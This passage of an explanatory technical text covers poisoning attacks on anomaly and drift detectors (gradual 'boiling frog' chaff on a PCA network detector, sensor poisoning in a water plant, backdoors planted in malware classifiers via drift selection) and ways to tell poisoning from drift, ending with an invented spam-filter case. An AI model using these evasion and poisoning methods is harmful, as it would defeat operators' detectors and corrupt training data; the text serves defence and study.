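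The same happens whenever software recalculates its baseline from recent results. For example, a weekly Kolmogorov-Smirnov test might compare the spam scores of 1,000 messages with those of 1,000 messages from the week before. If the share of messages that score below 0.3 falls by one percentage point a week, the typical gap at that score is 0.01, far below the 0.061 needed for an alarm. After 20 weeks the share has fallen by 20 points. A comparison with the first week would show this immediately, but the test compares each week only with the one before.

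A threshold that adjusts itself can hide even more. Some operators set a detector to flag the most unusual 1% of recent items. It then flags 1% of them every week, so the number of alarms looks stable even when the kind of item that triggers them changes.

### Boiling frogs on a research network

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, measured the absorption of anomalies on traffic from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main nodes. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns in which traffic on different links usually rises and falls together. The detector treats variation along those patterns as normal and flags any large remaining variation.

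The attacker in this study plans to flood one route through the network. During the week before the flood, he adds fluctuating junk traffic, called chaff, to the same route. When the detector retrains on that week's data, PCA models the fluctuations as one of the network's usual patterns.

| Poisoning before the attack | Floods the detector missed |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 4% more traffic on the affected links for a week | 8% |
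| 10% more traffic for a week | 24% |
| 5% more traffic each week for three weeks | 50% |

Rubinstein and colleagues call the gradual version a "Boiling Frog" strategy. If the weekly increases compound, the affected links carry about 16% more traffic by the end, so the last row reflects more total chaff as well as a longer attack. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) reports that an attacker who poisons gradually needs much less chaff and only moderately more time.

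This attack widens the range of traffic that counts as normal, whereas the attack on the radius model shifts the centre and leaves some old normal points outside. Accuracy on a fixed clean set of ordinary weeks would therefore probably change little, but detection on a fixed set of recorded floods would have fallen from 96% to 50%.

### Resistance in a water plant

In later experiments with industrial detectors, absorption was harder to cause, at least at first. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) used data from SWaT, a small water treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. The data include 36 attacks. In many of them, the attacker falsifies a sensor reading, for example by reporting a low water level so that the control system overfills a tank.

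Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. The researchers retrained it on recent readings that had raised no alarm, and simulated an attacker who controlled one sensor and knew everything about the detector.

Four of ten attacks got past the detector, and only in reduced form. In the strongest of the four, the false reading went beyond the sensor's usual limits by 55% of its normal range, compared with 89% in the original attack. One of the four needed no poisoning because the reduced attack was already too mild for the detector to flag, but a stricter alarm threshold stopped it. The other three failed once the detector also monitored two related sensors. Water level, inflow and valve state have to agree, and an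 attacker who falsifies only one of them has trouble keeping them consistent.

A year later, the same researchers and a co-author got a less reassuring result in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021). They simulated seven of the SWaT attacks against detectors that monitored three or four related sensors. After poisoning, a detector that evaluated two consecutive readings at a time missed all seven attacks, and one that evaluated 30 at a time missed six.

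The studies differ, so they don't directly contradict each other. In the 2020 study, most of the false readings lay far outside anything in the training data. In the 2021 study, the researchers simulated the attacks on normal training data because the true sensor values during the original attacks were unknown, and the simulated attacks were about as large as the sensor's normal range. In their tests on artificial signals, a false reading within the normal range was easier to make acceptable than one beyond it, which suggests why the size of the false readings matters. An operator should therefore expect more protection against an impossible reading than against an ordinary reading at the wrong time.

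Kravchik and colleagues tested several ways to make the detector more resistant:

- A stricter threshold forced the attacker to use more poison and stopped some attacks completely. On the SWaT data the threshold could go down to a quarter of its usual value without false alarms, but a plant with noisier sensors might have less room.
- Longer sequences of readings also made poisoning harder. They slightly reduced detection, from 0.846 with single readings to 0.828 with sequences of 30, on a scale that combines missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.
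- Two detectors in parallel, one for short sequences and one for long, raised the cost most clearly. On artificial signals, the attacker needed eight poisoned samples to defeat the short-sequence detector and five to defeat the long one, but 62 to defeat both together.

The radius model also explains why a stricter threshold helps. With a smaller radius, each attack point moves the centre less, and the intrusion lies more radii away. Kravchik and colleagues also point out that many of their attacks needed more poisoned samples than the detector had training data, and that in the time needed to inject them, ordinary changes in the plant could undo the poison or an employee could notice it.

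### When the most unusual items enter training first

In all these examples the detector trains on what it accepts, but some malware classifiers do nearly the opposite. A drift detector picks out the programs that differ most from the training data, human analysts label them, and the operator adds them to the next training set. This makes good use of the analysts' time, because a classifier is most likely to be wrong about unfamiliar programs.

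Retraining on recent data, which is meant to keep a classifier up to date, also gives an attacker a way to install a backdoor. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) considers an attacker who uploads harmless programs that all carry the same odd feature. The drift detector selects these programs because they look unfamiliar, and analysts correctly label them as harmless. After retraining, the classifier associates the feature with harmless software, so the attacker adds it to his malware to avoid detection.

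With a collection of Windows programs, adding 100 such files, less than half a percent of the training data, caused the retrained classifier to accept between 87% and 100% of the malware that carried the feature, depending on how the attacker had designed it. The researchers assumed the worst case, in which every newly added file was poison. In practice, benign new programs would take some of those places in the training set.

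The attacker also has to get his malware past the drift detector, or an analyst will inspect it. Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the detector more likely to catch it. Some drift detectors use an autoencoder that represents each program as a point and measures its distance from the centre of the harmless programs. As the number of poisoned files grew, the autoencoder had to tell them apart and ran out of room near the centre. It placed programs with the odd feature further out, where the detector was more likely to select them. An operator can't rely on this effect, because it depends on the autoencoder's design and size.

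Yang and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for the poisoned classifiers, but accuracy on a fixed clean set would probably have shown little sign of the poisoning, as with other backdoors.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is a permanent baseline. The operator keeps the score of an early trusted release and compares each later release's score with it, as well as with the previous release's score. As with the cumulative sum chart, out-of-date labels eventually set off the alarm. If the operator resets the baseline for that reason, somebody should look at the errors first and record the decision, because an automatic reset brings back the moving baseline.

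A frozen reference model gives more detail. The operator keeps running an old trusted version alongside the current one, without acting on the old version's results, and examines the items that the old version flags and the new one accepts. In the bearing example, the two would disagree from the seventh week. For a filter that handles a million messages a day, 2% disagreement is 20,000 messages, too many to read. But staff can label a random sample of 200 in about 17 minutes, at five seconds each, and that is enough to see whether the new version has adapted or has started letting scams through.

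As normal activity changes, the frozen version makes more mistakes, and these account for a growing share of the disagreements. The operator eventually has to replace it with a newer version. If the newer version has already absorbed an anomaly, the comparison can no longer reveal that anomaly. It is safer to check the replacement against known attacks first and to keep the old version in storage.

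Operators can also vet new data before training on it. Kloft and Laskov suggest caching new data, for example for 24 hours, and training on it only after reliably checking the false-alarm rate. Collecting a full day's data also makes it harder for an attacker to exploit an hour with little traffic. A longer delay gives users time to report scams and analysts time to find intrusions, so that staff can remove them before retraining. However, the filter then always lags behind spammers by at least the length of the delay. Reject On Negative Impact is a stricter form of vetting, with the same tendency to reject legitimate changes in the data.

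The false-alarm check needs more data than Kloft and Laskov used. With 500 held-out requests, a limit of 0.5% is 2.5 requests, so the operator stops all updates once a third request is flagged. With 10,000 requests, the limit is 50. The check will also stop updates when they are most needed, because a detector that follows a real change in normal traffic will flag more of the old held-out requests.

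Given the limit ν/(1 − ν), another precaution is to cap the share of the training window that any one source can supply. If no account can contribute more than 0.1% of the training mail, an attacker needs at least 100 accounts to reach 10%. This slows the attacker down, but spammers can open accounts in bulk, and a low cap also discards legitimate mail from large senders.

MemStream, an anomaly detector that Bhatia and colleagues published in 2022, vets new data itself. It keeps a small memory of recent normal items and scores each new item by its distance from the most similar ones in memory. It adds the new item, replacing the oldest, only if the score is below a threshold β, so a sudden large anomaly never enters the memory.

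But like the radius detector, it learns from the data it accepts and discards its oldest data, so an attacker who keeps every step below β may still be able to gradually shift what it accepts. A lower β limits the attacker to smaller steps, but if β is too low, the detector also rejects legitimate changes. Because it learns nothing from rejected items, it may then keep flagging the new normal activity until somebody raises β or retrains it.

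## Telling drift from poisoning after an alarm

When clean accuracy has fallen by more than chance can explain, the engineers have to decide whether to release the new filter. If they mistake drift for an attack, they reject good data and leave an outdated filter in service. The opposite mistake leads them to release a filter that has learned from poisoned data.

In the newsletter example, either mistake lowers live accuracy by nine points, but wrongly rejecting the new data is easier to undo, because the engineers still have the data and can retrain on them later. If they accept poisoned data, the poisoned filter becomes the baseline for later releases, and its decisions can end up as labels in the next training window.

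Let p be the probability that the alarm is due to an attack, C_a the harm from releasing a poisoned filter, and C_d the harm from holding back a good one. Holding the release does less harm on average if

p > C_d / (C_a + C_d)

If a poisoned release does five times as much harm as three months with an outdated filter, the engineers should hold the release when p, the probability that it is poisoned, is above 17%. But a three-day pause does about a thirtieth of the harm of a three-month delay, which lowers the threshold to under 1%. So a short investigation is worthwhile after almost any alarm, even though most alarms are false.

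### Poisoning that imitates drift

Korycki and Krawczyk (2022), in *Adversarial concept drift detection under poisoning attacks for robust data stream mining*, claim that existing drift detectors cannot tell real drift from drift that an attacker fakes with poisoned data, because they measure how much the new data differ from the old without analysing what the new items contain. They first made the claim in a 2020 preprint.

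Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two kinds of attack. In instance-based poisoning, the attacker inserts separate corrupted items, such as items with wrong labels. They say this does not trigger a false drift detection, but it can slow the model's adaptation to a real change or make it fit noise. In concept-based poisoning, the false items agree with one another and look like a real new pattern, so outlier filters miss them. The shops' rival does this when he reports every newsletter as spam.

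Concept-based poisoning can also hide a real change. If users start to reject a spammer's adverts, the spammer can use fake accounts to keep marking the adverts as wanted. Poison that looks new can waste the staff's time, because they have to label it before they know it is fake.

The term "adversarial drift" also has an older meaning. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) uses it for attackers changing their inputs to get past a deployed classifier, as spammers do when they disguise their messages in new ways. Retraining on correctly labelled examples of the new inputs is a good response to this kind of attack, but retraining on poisoned data lets the poisoning take effect. An operator who knows only that an attacker caused the drift therefore doesn't yet know whether to retrain.

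### A detector that resists false data

Korycki and Krawczyk built a drift detector from a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reproduce the data it receives. It works as follows:

1. The network compresses each labelled item, reconstructs its features and label, and measures the reconstruction error.
2. The detector averages the error over a batch of 25 to 100 items and tracks the trend from batch to batch.
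3. A statistical test checks whether the earlier trend helps to predict the later one. If it does not, the detector declares drift.

Two safeguards limit the effect of poison on the network. One reduces the influence of extreme items during training. The other models the noise in each input feature and switches off features that seem corrupted.

The researchers tested the detector on 12 data streams of 1 million to 9.6 million items. They either gave 5% to 25% of the items wrong labels at random or inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 items each. The false concepts totaled at most 25,000 items, or 2.5% of the shortest streams. They paired every detector with the same type of classifier and measured the classifier's accuracy.

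To summarize the damage, they propose a measure called Relative Loss of Robustness. If accuracy is M₀ on the clean stream and M_l at poisoning level l, then

RLR_l = (M₀ − M_l) / M₀

The formula measures the fraction of accuracy lost, so a fall from 90% to 72% gives 0.2, and lower is better. To combine several levels, the paper takes a weighted average and then divides by the number of levels again, so with five levels the result cannot exceed 0.2. But the published scores go up to 0.95, and the paper treats higher scores as better, so the printed formula cannot have produced them. They may represent the share of accuracy that remained. The ranking of the detectors is therefore easier to interpret than the size of the gaps between them.

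The table averages the published scores over the 12 streams.

| Poisoning | Items with labels | Robust detector | Best of five existing detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single items | All | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Whole concepts | All | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Single items | 5–30% | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Whole concepts | 5–30% | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The robust detector scored highest on every stream. Korycki and Krawczyk also report that under concept-based poisoning, classifiers paired with the existing detectors ended up less accurate than random guessing. Both safeguards helped against false concepts, where the average score was 0.35 with neither, 0.48 with only the limit on extreme items, 0.60 with only the noise model and 0.70 with both.

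These results suggest that the detector protects a classifier from false data, but not that it can identify an attack. The experiments measured accuracy, not how often the detector correctly distinguished poisoning from ordinary drift. To test that, researchers would have to give a detector both kinds of change and count its mistakes on each. *USAD* (2026) does this for a different problem, images that an attacker alters to fool an already trained classifier. Its detector caught all the attacks and raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of batches from a harmless shift.

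Korycki and Krawczyk assume that real drift becomes more common over time, while attacks tend to be periodic and make up a small part of the data. This is often plausible, but real drift can also start small, and an attacker can keep sending fake reports for months. The fake reports may also look exactly like honest ones, as in the newsletter example.

### Drift alarms on a poisoned network stream

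Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, examined whether drift detections coincide with poisoning. They continuously trained five classifiers on traffic from Internet-of-Things devices, such as connected cameras. They poisoned up to 100% of the training items by changing labels or adding noise to the features. Most of their analysis uses EDDM, a relative of DDM that tracks the distance between successive errors.

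In the run with the most drift detections, only one of the 24 coincided with a poisoned item. When the researchers changed labels, none did. They warn operators not to treat a drift detection as proof of poisoning.

The runs without poison support that warning. Three of the five classifiers produced 13 detections each on clean data, and a fourth produced 13 in one clean run and two in another. In every clean run with 13 detections, the classifier's scores match those of a program that always predicts the more common class. EDDM was probably reacting to appearances of the rarer class in the stream.

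The count of coinciding detections is weaker evidence. In the run with 24 detections, 40% of the training items were poisoned, so about ten detections should have coincided with poison by chance. The study also reports no coinciding detections in runs where every training label was wrong, so the count seems to measure something narrower than whether poisoning caused a detection. The study used only one dataset and did not repeat its runs.

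### Estimating clean accuracy without a clean set

Some operators have no test set they can trust. For them, Chang, Dost and colleagues (2023), in *Poison is Not Traceless*, propose Diva, a method that estimates what a classifier would score on clean data by examining only the suspect training data:

1. Collect many other datasets and make poisoned copies of them.
2. For each copy, measure how hard the classes are to separate, train a classifier, and record its accuracy on clean test data.
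3. Fit a model that predicts this clean accuracy from the measures of difficulty.
4. Train a classifier on the suspect data and measure its accuracy on those same data, usually by cross-validation.
5. Flag the data as poisoned if the measured accuracy exceeds the predicted clean accuracy by more than a chosen margin.

Diva works because a skilful attacker keeps accuracy on the poisoned data high while accuracy on clean data falls, whereas random label errors lower both at a similar rate. If measured accuracy is 90% and the operator tolerates a relative difference of 5%, Diva flags the data when the predicted clean accuracy is below 85.5%.

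Diva's predictions are too rough to replace a fixed clean set. In tests with label-flipping attacks on ten real datasets, the typical error was 10 to 12 percentage points, several times larger than the drops in accuracy that a spam filter's operator needs to detect. Diva ranked a poisoned dataset above a clean one 76% to 78% of the time for two of the attacks and 60% of the time for a weaker one, compared with 50% for random guessing.

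On simulated data, with one threshold for all problems, Diva wrongly flagged 28% of the clean datasets that were hard to classify. It also flagged half of the unpoisoned datasets with 40% random label errors. When the classes were easy to separate, as they are for a good spam filter, it missed every dataset with 5% or 10% of its labels poisoned. Chang and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold to each problem's difficulty.

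Diva was also not built to separate poisoning from drift. If the shops' rival gets every newsletter in the training window labelled as spam, the data are consistent and easy to classify, so Diva may not flag them.

### Follow-up tests in order

Since no detector can conclusively tell drift from poisoning, engineers have to gather evidence from outside the training data. Meanwhile, they can keep the old filter in service and store the new data without training on it. It makes sense to rule out software faults first, then find out which filter is better for users, and finally look for the source of the problem.

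The engineers start by scoring the old filter again with the current software. If its score has changed, something in the software or the test set has changed, and they should fix that before suspecting the data. If the score is the same, they should retrain on the previous release's data with the current training code. If the retrained filter scores lower than the old one, the training code is the likely cause.

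Neither check finds a fault that affects only new data, such as a recent bug that attaches users' reports to the wrong messages. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, propose a way to study such faults in deployed models. They reproduce both the change in the population and the data fault on older, labelled data, then estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair would improve it. In experiments with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally improved both estimates.

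Next, the provider labels a fresh sample of current mail through a channel the attacker does not control, and scores both filters on it. It could choose users at random and ask them whether they wanted particular messages, because staff can recognise most scams but can't know whether people still want their newsletters.

If the new filter does better on this sample, drift probably caused the fall in accuracy on the fixed set, and the engineers can release the new filter. If the old filter does better, the new one has learned something false from the new data, because of either an attack or a mistake in collecting labels. If the two do equally well, the new filter may only have lost accuracy on kinds of mail that no longer arrive.

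A random sample can miss poisoning of rare messages. If a scam makes up 0.05% of the mail, a sample of 2,000 contains about one example. It also can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger the attacker hasn't used yet. If an attack coincides with real drift, improvements on some mail can hide damage to other mail, so the engineers should also compare the filters on each group of mail separately.

To find the data responsible, the engineers retrain without the newest batch and then without one source at a time, using several random seeds for each. If clean accuracy recovers, the omitted data probably caused the drop. But leaving out honest reports of a change in taste also restores the old score, so a recovery does not show that the data were malicious.

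If nothing they leave out restores the score, the poison may be older than the newest batch or come from several sources. For example, if two sources each contain enough fake reports to mislead the filter, removing only one of them won't restore the score.

Engineers can also train a separate model on each source and look for one that behaves differently. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) shows mathematically that poisoning does not always make such models diverge more. Coordinated attackers can submit very similar updates, which partly offsets the divergence they cause. In the paper's model, the main effect of poison on divergence is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the malicious share, so the effect at a 5% share is about a fifth of the effect at 50%.

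The engineers then list the test messages that the filter used to classify correctly but now gets wrong, and check whether they share a sender, topic or language. If these new errors are scattered and the filter has corrected about as many old ones, the cause may be random variation in training. Scattered new errors with few corrections suggest poor labels or an attack on the whole filter. A cluster of new errors suggests that one kind of mail has changed or that someone has targeted it.

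Drift also affects related messages, so a cluster of errors is not evidence of poisoning. Staff can still use the cluster to decide where to collect more labels, because asking users about 200 messages of the affected kind will reveal more than asking about another 2,000 random ones. However, the fixed set may contain too few of these messages for a cluster to appear.

Finally, the engineers trace the suspect training items to the accounts that supplied them. Thousands of similar reports from accounts opened in the same week suggest an attack, while reports from many established accounts over several months suggest drift.

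This test provides the most evidence about intent, but it isn't conclusive. An attacker can hijack old accounts and report slowly, while honest users sometimes act together, for instance after a newspaper explains how to report an annoying sender. A provider that stored only messages and labels cannot run the test. The test may also find no false reports if the poison has correct labels, as with the watch spammer's harmless mail.

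### One alarm from start to finish

The numbers in this example are invented. A provider's old filter classifies 9,620 of 10,000 fixed test messages correctly, and a newly trained candidate classifies 9,480 correctly. The candidate gets 190 messages wrong that the old filter got right, and gets 50 right that the old filter got wrong, so z is about 9 and the choice of test messages cannot explain the fall. The engineers hold the release.

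They rerun the old filter with the current software, and it scores 9,620 as before. They also retrain on last quarter's data with the current code, and five runs score between 9,600 and 9,625. The software therefore does not explain the fall.

The provider then collects 2,000 recent messages from randomly chosen users who have agreed to help. The two filters disagree on 80 of them, so it asks the recipients about those 80. The old filter was right on 58 and the candidate on 22. This is strong evidence (z ≈ 4) that the candidate is worse on current mail, by about 1.8 percentage points, so the provider keeps the old filter.

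The engineers next retrain on different parts of the data, with three runs for each.

| Training data | Average correct answers |
|---|---|
| All new and old data | 9,483 |
| Without the newest month | 9,611 |
| Without reports from the website | 9,479 |
| Without reports from the mobile app | 9,604 |
| Without reports from partner companies | 9,486 |

The cause seems to be in last month's reports from the mobile app. The engineers examine the 190 lost test messages and find that 130 are job alerts that users wanted but the candidate blocks. The other 60 have no common theme and nearly balance the 50 gains.

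The newest month contains 4,000 app reports that mark job alerts as spam. Of these, 3,700 came from 310 accounts, all opened in the same week and used for almost nothing else. Established accounts sent the other 300, about as many as they send in an ordinary month.

An attack is now the most likely explanation, although a company could have opened 310 mailboxes for new employees and told them to report job alerts. The engineers can repair the filter before they settle this, because the recipients' answers show that the reports don't reflect what most users want. They remove the reports and retrain the filter, which then classifies 9,609 messages in the fixed set correctly. Before releasing the new version, they test it on another sample from users and check what else the 310 accounts reported.

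If the recipients had instead agreed with the candidate on 58 of the 80 messages, the same fall in clean accuracy and the same cluster of job alerts would have pointed to drift. The engineers would then have asked users about more job alerts, released the candidate if those answers also matched its labels, and corrected the out-of-date labels in the fixed set.
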